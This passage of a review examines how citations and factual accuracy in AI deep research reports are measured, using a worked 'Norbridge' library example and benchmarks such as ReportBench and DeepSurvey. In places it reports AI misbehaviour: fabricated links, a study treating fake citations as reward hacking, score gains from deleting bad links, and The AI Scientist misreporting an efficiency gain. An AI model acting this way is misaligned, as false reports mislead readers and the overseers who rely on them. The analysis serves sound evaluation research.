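Dead links are a weaker reason for extra citations. About 15 percent of the listed sources in the *DeepTRACE* audit couldn't be opened, and at that rate a reader with two independent links would find both unavailable only about 2 percent of the time. Onweller and colleagues found that the 14 more recent models they tested consistently produced working links, so a backup would rarely have helped on the day of the test. Those links may still fail in a few years, but Onweller and colleagues leave that question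 to future research.

### What a fair measure would exempt

A fair measure would start with the fewest cited sources that support a statement, then allow for extra ones that serve a purpose. For a statement $s$ that its citations support, let $|C|$ be the number of cited sources and $k$ the smallest number of them that support it together. Let $e$ be the number of additional sources with a good reason to be there. Then

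$$\text{surplus}(s) = |C| - k - e$$

S2 has three citations and needs one, so its surplus is two if the newspaper copied its figure from the annual report. If the newspaper made its own count, B is exempt and the surplus is one. S1 has no surplus. The formula doesn't apply to S3 because D doesn't support it, which is misattribution. The Norbridge report therefore has one or two surplus citations out of five.

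The exemption should cover independent evidence for an important or disputed claim, and perhaps one backup source for a page that readers may not be able to open. It shouldn't cover ten news articles based on the same press release. Sources for the two sides of a disagreement need no exemption, because the statement depends on both and so both already count toward $k$.

*To Answer or to Abstain* uses a training reward that defines a redundant citation as one that repeats information from another citation. The definition makes no exception for sources that independently confirm a claim, so an agent trained with this reward could learn to drop useful second sources along with useless ones.

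Independence is the hardest part to check automatically. Yuan and colleagues found that simple programs had difficulty even recognizing two versions of the same fact. When the programs matched numbers and key phrases, human reviewers judged only 21 percent of the matches correct. Two small language models did better, but one missed about half of the cases in which an image and a passage stated the same fact. To decide whether B is redundant, a judge would also have to find out where the reporter got the number, which may not be in the article.

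## Checking statements that carry no citation

An uncited statement has no linked page to compare it with, so the checker has to choose one of two tests. A *truth* test checks whether the statement is correct, using evidence from a web search. A *grounding* test checks whether anything the system retrieved supports it. In the Norbridge report, S5 (the building was once a corn exchange) passes the truth test but fails the grounding test. S6 (no other library in the county opens on Sundays) fails both.

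The result of a grounding test depends on what counts as retrieved. Some checkers read only the pages that the report cites, while *DeepTRACE* reads every source on the report's list. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) uses the system's working papers. Its annotators compare a sentence with the research plan, the one-page notes that each research agent wrote, and a numbered list of every web address the agents verified. If one of those notes mentions the corn exchange and cites a local history page, but the writer agent drops the link, S5 would pass against the notes and fail against the cited pages. Checking against working papers can also be too lenient, because the plan usually has no citations and a sentence copied from it could count as faithful even if no web page supports it.

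### ReportBench's six verdicts

Li and colleagues chose the truth test for the uncited statements in ReportBench. Their procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the factual statements that are not already on its list of cited ones. Its instructions are to keep specific, checkable claims and to leave out common knowledge, opinion, analysis and vague remarks.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with web search, judge each statement three times. The only answers allowed are true and false.
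3. The majority of the six verdicts decides, and the share of votes becomes a confidence score.

*Factual accuracy* is the share of statements that the majority calls true.

Six is an awkward number of votes because it allows a tie, and the paper gives no rule for one. If each verdict is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{tie}) = \binom{6}{3}\,p^3(1-p)^3$$

With six votes and $p$ = 0.8, the majority is right 90.1 percent of the time and wrong 1.7 percent, and the other 8.2 percent are ties. Breaking ties with a coin toss would raise the success rate to 94.2 percent, the same as with five votes, so the sixth vote does not improve accuracy.

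However, the six verdicts are unlikely to be independent. A model that misreads a search result once may well misread it three times. If each model always repeated its first verdict, there would effectively be only two votes, and every disagreement between Pro and Flash would be a tie. If each model were also right 80 percent of the time, independently of the other, 32 percent of statements would end in a tie. The two models come from the same company and generation, so they probably share some mistakes. Shared mistakes produce fewer ties but more unanimous wrong answers, which get the highest confidence score.

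Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged reports from Google's deep research system, which the researchers had run with the 2.5 Pro setting on. An error learned in training could therefore affect both the report and the verdict on it, although searching the web should catch some such errors. The results show no obvious favoritism, since Google's system scored below OpenAI's. But the paper reports no human check of the verdicts, so their error rate is unknown.

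The lack of a "cannot tell" option matters most for obscure facts. If no website mentions Norbridge's corn exchange, a judge has to guess, and a cautious one might call S5 false because it found nothing.

The common-knowledge filter changes the denominator. S4 says that public libraries lend books, and the score for the three uncited Norbridge statements depends on what GPT-4o removes:

| Removed by the filter | Statements left | Factual accuracy |
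|---|---|---|
| Nothing | S4, S5, S6 | 2/3 (67%) |
| S4, as common knowledge | S5, S6 | 1/2 (50%) |
| S4, and S5 as too vague because it gives no date | S6 | 0/1 (0%) |

The filter also removes analysis, and much unsupported material is analysis. For example, the claim that Sunday opening has brought more people into the library goes beyond the attendance figures, but GPT-4o might class it as interpretation and filter it out before it reaches the judges.

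Some statements probably reach the judges by mistake. The sentence "The new hours began in the spring" comes just after S1 and has no link of its own, so ReportBench would probably treat it as uncited even though S1's citation covers it. If ReportBench's uncited group contains many sentences like this, the group's accuracy may partly reflect statements that do have a source.

### Errors per report

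OpenAI's system averaged 38.9 uncited statements per report, and the judges called 95.83 percent of them true. Multiplying 38.9 by the remaining 4.17 percent gives about 1.6 false statements per report. The last two columns below use the same calculation.

| System | Uncited statements per report | Judged true | Uncited, judged false | Cited, no match with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 38.9 | 95.83% | 1.6 | 18.6 |
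| Gemini Deep Research | 49.6 | 92.21% | 3.9 | 26.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with search tools | 17.1 | 92.64% | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search tools | 9.4 | 96.08% | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search tools | 11.5 | 98.52% | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| o3 with search tools | 11.5 | 82.22% | 2.0 | 11.1 |

For every system, failures among cited statements outnumber false uncited statements, by more than eleven to one for OpenAI's. This doesn't mean that readers should trust sentences without links, because the uncited column counts false statements, while the last column counts statements that differ from the linked page. The last column also counts a statement once for each link and includes dead links.

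*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests investment reports, describes a true statement with a bad citation. A report gave the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as $35 billion, which other sources confirm, but cited a page that could not be found. The researchers looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and concluded that the page had never existed. ReportBench would count this statement as a failure, but if the report had left out the link, the statement would go to the truth test and pass.

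Deleting bad links could therefore improve a system's results without making any statement more accurate. If OpenAI's system removed the citations from its 18.6 failures, and 80 percent of those statements were true, its match rate would rise from 79 to 100 percent, while the accuracy of its uncited statements would fall only from 96 to about 91 percent.

Li and colleagues applied the truth test only to uncited statements, but a fair comparison would apply it to cited statements too. Even then, the two groups might differ in difficulty, because a careful writer cites exact figures and recent findings but not background, which is easier to get right.

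Ben Avraham and colleagues test the truth of cited and uncited statements alike. Their program writes a neutrally worded search query for each claim and judges the claim by what the search finds, ignoring the report's own citations. To test the program, they wrote 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, each with a page that supported it. As they replaced more of the true claims with false ones, the citation score from DeepResearch Bench stayed the same, while their truth score fell roughly in line with the rise in the actual error rate.

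They also scored three open-source research systems. "Citation integrity" combines the share of claims that have a citation and the share of cited claims that match their source.

| System | Citation integrity | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 15.92 | 44.64 |
| Smolagents Open Deep Research | 4.78 | 58.15 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 1.03 | 55.09 |

The system with the best citations had the lowest factuality score. A comparison of three systems built on different language models isn't enough to establish that citing makes a report less accurate, but it does show that a citation score is a poor substitute for a factuality score. The factuality scores are also far below ReportBench's 82 to 99 percent. The two studies used different systems, questions and procedures, so neither set of figures gives a general error rate for AI research reports.

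### Faithfulness and groundedness

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, tested whether deep research systems can revise their own reports. They needed to know whether revision damaged the citations, so they calculated two scores from the same verdicts. Let $E$ be all the factual claims in a report, $E_{\text{cited}}$ those with at least one citation, and $S$ those that their cited pages support:

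$$\text{Citation faithfulness} = \frac{|S|}{|E_{\text{cited}}|} \qquad\qquad \text{Claim groundedness} = \frac{|S|}{|E|}$$

The Norbridge report scores 2/3 for faithfulness and 2/6 for groundedness. S4 stays in the denominator because the instructions for extracting claims don't exclude common knowledge.

The paper describes groundedness as the share of claims that external evidence can verify, but the judge receives only the pages cited for each claim. An uncited claim can therefore never count as grounded, even if it is true or another source on the list supports it, so in practice the metric measures citation recall.

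These are the average counts for the first drafts of the four systems that cite sources. The percentages are calculated from the counts and differ by a few points from the paper's averages over individual reports.

| System | Claims | Cited | Supported | Faithfulness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o4-mini version) | 64.0 | 29.3 | 20.6 | 70% | 32% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 153.1 | 125.8 | 96.4 | 77% | 63% |
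| LangChain | 62.0 | 35.7 | 27.3 | 76% | 44% |
| DR Tulu (open model) | 84.5 | 62.9 | 43.0 | 68% | 51% |

OpenAI's system and DR Tulu score similarly on faithfulness, but DR Tulu scores much higher on groundedness because it cites three-quarters of its claims, while OpenAI's system cites fewer than half. About 35 of the 64 claims in an average OpenAI report had no citation, and all of them count as ungrounded. ReportBench's judges accepted 96 percent of the uncited statements from another version of the same product. The two evaluations also used different tasks, but the gap between 0 and 96 percent acceptance of uncited statements comes mostly from the choice of test.

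When Chen and colleagues asked Perplexity's system to reflect on its report and revise it, 68 percent of the revised versions had no citations. The average number of claims fell from 153 to 123, but the number supported by a cited page fell from 96 to 9, which lowered groundedness from 63 to about 8 percent. The remaining sentences may have been as true as before, and if so, a test of truth would have shown no decline.

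Faithfulness fell even further, by 56 to 67 points depending on the set of questions. Part of this drop seems to come from the scoring. A report with no cited claims has a faithfulness of 0/0, and the size of the drop suggests that such reports were scored as zero.

Milder requests also left statements without their sources. After a request to change only the format, OpenAI's reports had slightly fewer claims but about five more uncited ones. Some of these may be restatements, since the requests included adding a summary or a glossary. When told to reflect, LangChain's system added about 11 claims per report, but the number of supported claims rose by fewer than two. More detailed editing instructions and a separate revising agent both helped OpenAI's system preserve its content, but citation faithfulness still fell well below the first draft's.

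### Separate verdicts for the citation and the fact

Groundedness separates cited from uncited material, but it leaves truth out. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, give a claim one verdict for its citation and another for its truth. Their benchmark compares reports by nine systems on 40 tasks. If a doubtful claim could change a score, the judge quotes it exactly and asks a second model a narrow question about it. That model works in two stages:

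1. It reads the pages cited in the same paragraph or table row and decides whether they support the claim. The possible verdicts are supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. It also gives a verdict on the claim's truth.
2. If necessary, it searches for further evidence. This can change the verdict on truth, but the verdict on the citation is already final.

A bad citation therefore remains bad even if someone later finds a good source. The rules would probably produce the verdicts below for some of the examples above.

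| Claim | Citation | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| S1, if the annual report misprinted the month | Supported | Contradicted |
| S3, 72 percent want Sunday opening to continue | Partial | Insufficient material |
| S5, the building was a corn exchange | Not cited | Supported, if the search finds a local history |
| S6, no other library opens on Sundays | Not cited | Contradicted |
| The $35 billion Ansys deal | Insufficient material | Supported |

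A single score would hide most of these differences. The judge can also answer "Insufficient material", an option ReportBench lacks. Under the instructions, failing to open a page does not count as evidence against the claim.

In one case, Gemini's report on removing alcohol from wine gave operating temperatures for a machine called a spinning cone column, but the study it cited was about a different technology, GoLo. The check exposed the mismatch, and the judge lowered the report's score for that criterion from 4 to 3 out of 5.

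Wu and colleagues check only claims that might affect a judgment, so their method doesn't produce an error rate for a whole report. It also hasn't yet shown an overall benefit. Their evaluator's choice matched a human reviewer's on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, both with and without the results of the checks. But this is weak evidence against the checks, because the reviewer was choosing the better report and a few corrected facts will seldom change that choice. The verifier also made mistakes. Sometimes a source that wouldn't open led to a lower score, contrary to the instructions.

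### Which statements needed a citation

Neither test determines whether the writer should have cited a source. S4 and S5 are both true and uncited, but only S5 leaves a reader wondering where the information came from.

*ScientistOne* (2026), an automated research system, has the strictest rule. Its writer must tag every claim with its evidence or mark it "unsourced", and the system then deletes the unsourced claims. In the Norbridge report, this rule would remove the false S6, but also the true S5 and the harmless S4.

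*DEER* is more lenient. It separates claims that inherit a citation or need none from type F claims, which need a source but have none. The paper's example of type F is the claim that new solar panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. *DEER* doesn't check whether they can, so a type F claim lowers the report's evidence coverage whether it is true or false.

The number of type F claims is uncertain because models often sort claims into the wrong type, and the more expensive GPT-5.2 did worse at this than GPT-5-mini. The sorting is difficult partly because common knowledge depends on the reader. A resident of Norbridge may need no source for a claim about the corn exchange, and a specialist needs none for much of the introduction to a scientific survey.

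Checkers also differ in how far they let a citation reach. *DEER* lets a citation in an earlier section support a claim. *Nomad* (2026), which checks the numbers in research reports, looks for evidence near the number. If a passage has its own citation but only a more distant one supports the number, *Nomad* counts the number as misattributed. The stricter rule makes sense for numbers, because a reader checking one shouldn't have to open every source in the previous section.

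S6 needs different treatment because there may be no page to cite for a claim that something doesn't exist. The library's annual report wouldn't normally list what other libraries don't do. The system could instead describe its search: "The websites of the county's other libraries list no Sunday hours." A reader or a checker could repeat that search and would find the two libraries that do open on Sundays.

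## Whether wider coverage costs accuracy

A report with wider coverage uses more sources and makes more statements, any of which can be wrong. Onweller and colleagues conclude that current language models face a "fundamental trade-off" between thorough research and factual reliability. If they are right, developers can reduce errors only by having their systems read fewer sources or make fewer statements.

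Wider coverage could lower accuracy through dilution or interference. Dilution happens when a system uses its best material first, so later additions are weaker and lower the average without reducing the number of sound statements. An example would be adding five poorly sourced statements about neighboring towns to the Norbridge report. Interference happens when extra reading introduces errors into statements the system would otherwise have got right, which can reduce the number of sound statements. For instance, a system that read about several towns might give Norbridge another town's attendance figure.

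### Longer reference lists

ReportBench compares each report's references with those of the expert survey the request was based on. *Precision* is the share of the report's references that also appear in the survey's list, and *recall* is the share of the survey's references that the report cites.

| System | References per report | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 32.42 | 0.145 | 0.036 |
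| o3 with search tools | 12.26 | 0.299 | 0.031 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 9.89 | 0.385 | 0.033 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with search tools | 6.74 | 0.337 | 0.021 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search tools | 5.47 | 0.237 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search tools | 4.27 | 0.269 | 0.010 |

Google's system listed about 22 more references than OpenAI's. The number of extra matches this brought can be estimated from precision or from recall, since the expert lists averaged 153 references:

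$$32.42 \times 0.145 - 9.89 \times 0.385 \approx 0.9 \qquad\qquad 153 \times (0.036 - 0.033) \approx 0.5$$

The estimates differ because both multiply averages taken over many reports. By either estimate, only about 0.5 to 1 of the 22 extra references, or 2 to 4 percent, were on the expert list. Li and colleagues conclude that Google's system "tends to overgenerate citations".

The paper's discussion mistakenly gives 32.42 and 9.89 as the numbers of cited statements. The correct numbers are 96.2 and 88.2, so the two systems differed far more in how many sources they used than in how many statements they cited.

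The length of the expert lists also limits recall. Even with perfect precision, OpenAI's system could have reached only about 6 percent recall and Google's 21 percent. Li and colleagues treat recall as a secondary signal, partly because many references in a survey support the same point. But recall can be low even when the target list is short. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), seven newer research agents looked for up to 20 papers on how a heart muscle protein binds calcium, and the best agent missed about half of the experts' references.

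These results are consistent with dilution, but they concern which sources the systems chose, not whether those sources support the text. The match rate, which measures support, was 73 percent for Google's system and 79 percent for OpenAI's. Across all six systems, the match rate shows no clear relation to the number of references. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed fewer than 6 references per report and had a match rate of only 45 percent.

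### Expert lists as a standard

A reference missing from the expert list may still be a good one. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, asked a language model to rate how relevant the references in 250 computer science papers were to those papers. The model rated 51 percent of the human authors' references as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86 and 88 percent for equally long lists chosen by the two best ranking programs.

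Some of the low-rated references served a good purpose, such as crediting software or a standard method. Personal connections also seem to affect what people cite, since about 5.1 percent of the human references shared an author with the citing paper, compared with about 2 percent of the programs' choices.

The comparison favors the programs, however. Like the judge, they used the full text of the citing paper and the title and abstract of each candidate. A program that selects papers by topic will do well with a judge that rates them by topic. Sahu and colleagues did not check the judge against human ratings. ReportBench also uses literature surveys, whose references are probably more relevant to their topics than those of ordinary papers. The 51 percent therefore can't be used to correct ReportBench's precision scores, but it does suggest that those scores understate how many references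 were useful.

The same study shows how dilution depends on ranking quality. Two of its programs ranked the same pool of candidate papers. One had a language model argue for and against each paper before scoring it, and the other compared embeddings, which are numerical representations of the texts.

| List length | Precision, debate | Recall, debate | Precision, embeddings | Recall, embeddings |
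|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 papers | 9.6% | 5.1% | 16.8% | 9.6% |
| 100 papers | 4.5% | 12.2% | 8.0% | 22.2% |
| 1,000 papers | 1.5% | 39.9% | 1.9% | 51.9% |

Precision fell as the lists got longer under both methods, as expected from dilution. But the embeddings had higher precision and recall than the debate method at every length. Their top 100 papers had nearly the same precision as the debate method's top 20 and more than four times the recall. A developer who switches to a better ranking method can therefore lengthen the list with little loss of precision.

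Papers found late in a search may be few but still valuable. *ScholarQuest* (2026) traces an agent looking for 11 papers on summarizing videos with reinforcement learning. Its first four searches found nine. It found the other two by following citations and had all 11 after 20 tool calls. Two rival systems stopped at seven and eight.

### The search-depth experiment

The strongest evidence for a trade-off comes from an experiment by Onweller and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as research agents under seven limits on tool calls, from 2 to 150. The table gives the share of citations that passed their fact check, the strictest of the three tests described earlier.

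| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

More than 92 percent of links worked and more than 92 percent of pages were relevant at every depth. The researchers suspect interference, meaning that the models found suitable pages but mixed up facts as the number of sources grew.

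GPT-5.4's score fell by 61.9 percentage points, or 79 percent of its starting value, and Claude's fell by 22.1 points, or 28 percent. The abstract gives the average drop as "approximately 42%", but this figure is in percentage points, and the two results differ too much for an average to describe either model well.

The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage. If each is a simple share of all the citations at that depth, 78.6 percent could come from as few as 14 citations, with 11 passing. Claude's 80.0 percent could be 4 out of 5, and its 57.9 percent could be 11 out of 19. All 14 rows of results fit totals below 150, while the main test included 2,159 link checks for GPT-5.4 alone. Each depth may therefore represent only a few reports, although multiples of these totals would fit too.

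Even with the smallest possible totals, GPT-5.4's decline is too large to be chance. Its 95 percent confidence interval is about 52 to 92 percent at 2 calls and 11 to 24 percent at 150 calls. Claude's intervals overlap heavily (38 to 96 percent and 36 to 77 percent), but its steady decline across the table is some evidence of a real effect. All of these intervals are too narrow, because citations from the same report tend to succeed or fail together.

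The same reconstruction is weak evidence of both dilution and interference. GPT-5.4 would have had 11 supported citations at 2 calls, 45 at 10 and 20 at 150. The rise from 11 to 45 fits dilution, since the agent gained many supported citations while its average fell. Dilution can't explain the later drop from 45 to 20, which would require interference, a different set of questions or a fault in the measurement.

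### Other explanations for the decline

The rule that a closing citation covers all the uncited sentences before it may distort the score. Suppose a citation supports its own sentence 80 percent of the time and never supports the sentences before it. The score is then 80 percent if every sentence has its own citation, but 40 percent if one uncited sentence comes before each cited one. GPT-5.4's fall from 79 to 46 percent between 2 and 10 calls could therefore reflect a change in how it placed citations.

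Deeper searches may also turn up longer documents, where the relevant fact appears further into the text. If the fact check covered only the opening of each document, which is unclear from the paper, it would reject more correct citations as the search went deeper.

The statements probably change too. After two tool calls, an agent may write a short report of easily found facts, while after 150 it may attempt comparisons and obscure figures that are harder to support. The harder statements would then lower the average, though the easy ones might be as accurate as before. An experiment could separate these explanations by having the agent answer the same narrow questions at every number of tool calls, with a judge that checks the answers against whole sources.

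Finally, the researchers set only a maximum number of calls, and the paper doesn't report how many the agents made. If an agent stopped after 60 calls, raising its limit from 100 to 150 would make no difference.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on later models. The closest test is in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), where researchers gave two agents 100 questions, each with a misleading hint, and raised the number of results per search from 5 to 20. The share of target documents among the results rose by 8.6 percentage points, while accuracy changed by 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −5 to 6. The agents didn't open the target pages any more often, so most of the extra material could not have affected them much. The test used short answers and changed the number of results per search, not the number of searches.

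Other systems have benefited from more searching. In *Argus* (2026), accuracy kept rising as the developers increased the number of parallel searchers to 64. The searchers produced 25.6 million tokens, but the agent directing them saw only a 21,500-token summary, organized as a graph of the evidence. Each searcher also had a specific gap to fill. According to the paper, running independent searches and merging them afterwards stops helping, because the searches overlap and the merging agent runs out of context space.

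*Marco DeepResearch* (2026) agrees that extra turns can widen coverage but warns that early mistakes accumulate in the agent's notes. Its system sometimes discards its notes and starts again, and it checks each candidate answer. Both papers measure the accuracy of answers, so neither shows whether the citations in a long report would support its claims.

Comparisons of finished reports don't show a general penalty for length either. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and work-related research tasks, longer reports tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.60. But Hy4 Preview scored 49.7 percent with about 10,000 characters per report, while Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro scored 43.1 percent with about 12,000. The correlation is across different models, so it doesn't show how one model's score would change if it wrote longer reports.

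### Links that never existed

Fabricated links are another test, because a system that supplies more links might invent a larger share of them. Delip Rao, Eric Wong and Chris Callison-Burch measured fabricated links in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They call a link *non-resolving* if it fails to connect or returns an error, excluding errors that usually mean the site is blocking automated visitors. They look up each non-resolving link in the Wayback Machine. If the archive has a copy, they call the link *stale*, meaning the page once existed. Otherwise, they count it as fabricated.

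They applied this test to ten systems' answers to the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench. The table shows six of the systems, and the values in its last column are estimated from the averages.

| System | Links per task | Stale | Fabricated | Fabricated links per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113.1 | 5.2% | 13.3% | 15.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41.2 | 6.6% | 3.5% | 1.4 |
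| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 24.3 | 0.8% | 4.6% | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17.4 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o with search | 3.9 | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 3.4 | 0.0% | 5.4% | 0.2 |

Rao and colleagues describe the relation between volume and reliability as "if anything, inverse". They also report that the two deep research agents together fabricated 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for the eight simpler systems. But Google's agent supplied 73 percent of the two agents' links and so dominates their average. OpenAI's agent supplied more links than any of the simpler systems and fabricated a smaller share than six of the eight.

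Across all ten systems, the rank correlation between the number of links per task and the share of links fabricated is −0.2. Excluding Google's agent, it is −0.65, meaning that systems that gave more links tended to fabricate a smaller share of them. Nine systems from three companies are too few to establish a general rule, but these results don't support the idea that giving more links in itself causes fabrication.

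Results were just as uneven on a second set of questions, with newer models. GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 links per question, and 8.5 percent of them did not resolve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer links, 28.3, but had a higher failure rate, 9.4 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 10.7 and had the lowest failure rate, 4.2 percent.

Rao and colleagues suggest that Google's agent may combine the addresses of several pages it has read into one, while OpenAI's may be limited to citing pages it has visited. They couldn't inspect either system to check. If they are right, the difference comes from the agents' design, because an agent that can only copy addresses from its search results can't invent one, however many it cites.

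The fabrication rates are also less certain than they look. If a real page disappeared before the Wayback Machine saved a copy, the test would count its link as fabricated. Such errors would inflate the rates, which the paper calls conservative lower bounds.

### Asking for more citations

Users and developers can also demand more citations without giving the system more evidence. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four AI systems write 36 academic-style documents under prompts of varying strictness. They checked the references automatically against three databases of scholarly works. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. Prompts without such requirements more often produced unsupported claims about concepts.

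In the Norbridge report, a system that could leave sentences uncited might give no source for S6, the false claim that no other library in the county opens on Sundays. Under a strict prompt, it might cite an invented county directory for the same claim, which would change the kind of error without removing it. The sample was small, however, averaging nine documents per system.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) ran a larger test of the effect of the request itself, keeping each model fixed and changing only the prompt. It used 900 questions about American case law, computing research and medicine. A third asked for well-known works, a third for obscure ones and a third for works that don't exist.

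Naboulsi tested twelve open models. Three were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other nine were further trained to follow instructions or produce preferred answers. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained models. The effect was 47.8 percentage points larger than in the base models, partly because the base models fabricated less when asked for citations. Longer answers might contain more fabrications simply because they are longer, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for an answer of the same length without citations. The citation request raised fabrication by 28.4 points more than this prompt did, or by 12.6 points more in the analysis as originally registered.

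Naboulsi acknowledges that the models may simply have been following instructions, since a model asked for a source will tend to supply one. The judge also mistook some real works for fabrications when its web searches worked poorly, so some of the fabrication rates are too high. The models were mid-sized, and the questions tested what they remembered from training. A research agent with a good search tool can look for a source before citing one. The result therefore suggests that demanding citations is risky when the search has found no source.

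### Better support without more citations

If a trade-off between coverage and accuracy were unavoidable, a system could not improve its citations without covering less. *DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes literature surveys and compares it with four earlier ones. All five used the same language model, MiMo-V2.5, so the differences come from the rest of their design. The table shows DeepSurvey and the two strongest earlier systems. Its recall figures cover only statements that have a citation.

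| System | Citations per sentence | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSurvey | 0.249 | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| DeepSurvey | 0.287 | 63.0% | 56.9% |
| SurveyForge | 0.307 | 50.3% | 42.1% |

DeepSurvey cited less often per sentence than SurveyForge and more often than AutoSurvey, but its citations were better than those of both. It also scored slightly higher for comprehensiveness, with 8.9 out of 10 compared with 8.7 for each of the others. Yang and colleagues credit the way the system assigns sources. It takes notes on the full text of papers where available, decides which papers belong in each section before writing, and checks each paragraph against its assigned papers.

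DeepSurvey had higher recall than the best rival under all three judges, but the size of its lead varied. The lead was 12.7 percentage points in the main test, which used MiMo-V2.5 itself as the judge, but only 4.7 points with GPT-5-mini and 5.2 with Gemini 3 Flash.

Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Performance fell most without the part that widens the search by following citations from paper to paper and then filters out irrelevant results. When a simple database search replaced it, recall fell from 63.0 to 44.7 percent and precision from 56.9 to 40.6 percent. In this system, a wider search followed by strict filtering made the citations more accurate.

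However, when DeepSurvey ran without the part that compares papers with each other, its citation recall and precision rose by about half a percentage point, while its depth score fell from 7.9 to 7.3. The researchers call this a mild trade-off, but DeepSurvey's citation scores typically varied by about five points between runs, so the half-point gain could easily be chance.

### When reading more gets in the way

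Dilution is hard to avoid entirely, because strong sources run out however well a system ranks them. Interference depends much more on how a system handles what it reads. *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, by Eran Hirsch and colleagues, traces errors to individual agents in three open-source research systems. In one system, the agent that summarized one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9 percent of the sampled sentences. In another, the agent that summarized all the pages from a search together made mistakes in 62 percent. These counts include missing citations as well as invented facts, and the agents used different models, so combining pages can't account for the whole gap.

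Hirsch and colleagues then told the main agent not to use uncited information and replaced the research notes with excerpts from the original pages. Citation recall rose by about five percentage points, and the quality of the reports did not fall.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) reports the most controlled test. A small language model running on a laptop wrote cited answers to 63 research questions, using papers found by a search in one condition and the papers that experts had cited on the topic in the other. Supplying the experts' papers greatly increased the model's coverage of them. Chaganti also varied how much of each paper the model received.

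| Characters shown per paper | Papers supplied | Share of expert list cited | Cited statements with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Found by search | 40% | 45% |
| 400 | Expert list | 63% | 37% |
| 1,500 | Found by search | 40% | 58% |
| 1,500 | Expert list | 60% | 58% |

When the model was shown 400 characters of each paper, the condition with wider coverage had less support, which is consistent with a trade-off. With 1,500 characters, the gap in support disappeared, while coverage remained 20 percentage points higher. A second judge also found that showing more text improved support, but rated support in the two conditions as only roughly equal. The model was given the right papers, which is easier than finding them, so the experiment shows what is possible once the search has succeeded.

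The trade-off returns if the total amount of text is fixed. Chaganti's model could hold 8,192 tokens, of which up to 2,000 were for the answer. At about four characters per token, the rest could fit roughly 60 papers at 400 characters each, or 16 at 1,500. Once that space is full, adding papers means reading less of each one. Larger systems have more room and can read pages separately, keeping only the relevant passages, but time and cost still limit them.

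The evidence therefore suggests that the trade-off comes mainly from how systems are designed. A system that widens its search without improving how it ranks, reads and combines its sources will probably become less accurate. The fall in GPT-5.4's scores may be an example, but too few details of the experiment are known to conclude that every system must behave this way.

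## What these errors cost readers and institutions

A deep research system can write a report in minutes, but checking the report can take a working day. Readers who skip the check may trust the report more than they should, and organizations that publish it may have to withdraw it.

### The time it takes to check

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that the main cost of verifying a research report is now tracing, not reading. The reader has to find the passage behind each sentence and work out what the system ignored and where its sources conflict. Rasheed and colleagues call an agent auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them. They define *audit effort* as the average time an expert needs per claim:

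$$\text{AEff} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} T_c$$

Here $C$ is a representative sample of the report's claims, and $T_c$ is the number of minutes the expert spends on claim $c$. The expert receives the claim, its sources and a record of the reasoning that connects them.

The paper is a proposal that supports its argument with a case rather than measured times. The AI Scientist, an automated research system, reported that it had made training more efficient, although its experiments had used 23 percent more computation. Independent evaluators spent hours reading code and logs to find out what happened, which was about as much work as doing the research themselves. A report based on web pages should be easier to trace.

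Two small studies give a rough idea of how long it takes to check a claim. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used AI tools to check claims in data-driven articles and averaged 6.0 verdicts in 24.3 minutes, or about 4 minutes each. In *Althea* (2026), eight people took 10 to 15 minutes to check one claim with ordinary web tools. Checking a cited statement probably takes closer to 4 minutes, because the reader knows from the citation where to look, but neither study used deep research reports.

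A long report can realistically contain 90 cited statements. OpenAI's system averaged 88 in ReportBench, and *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found typical values of 74 and 78 in-text citations per report in its two rounds of tests. Checking 90 statements takes 6 hours at 4 minutes each, or 15 to 22.5 hours at 10 to 15 minutes each.

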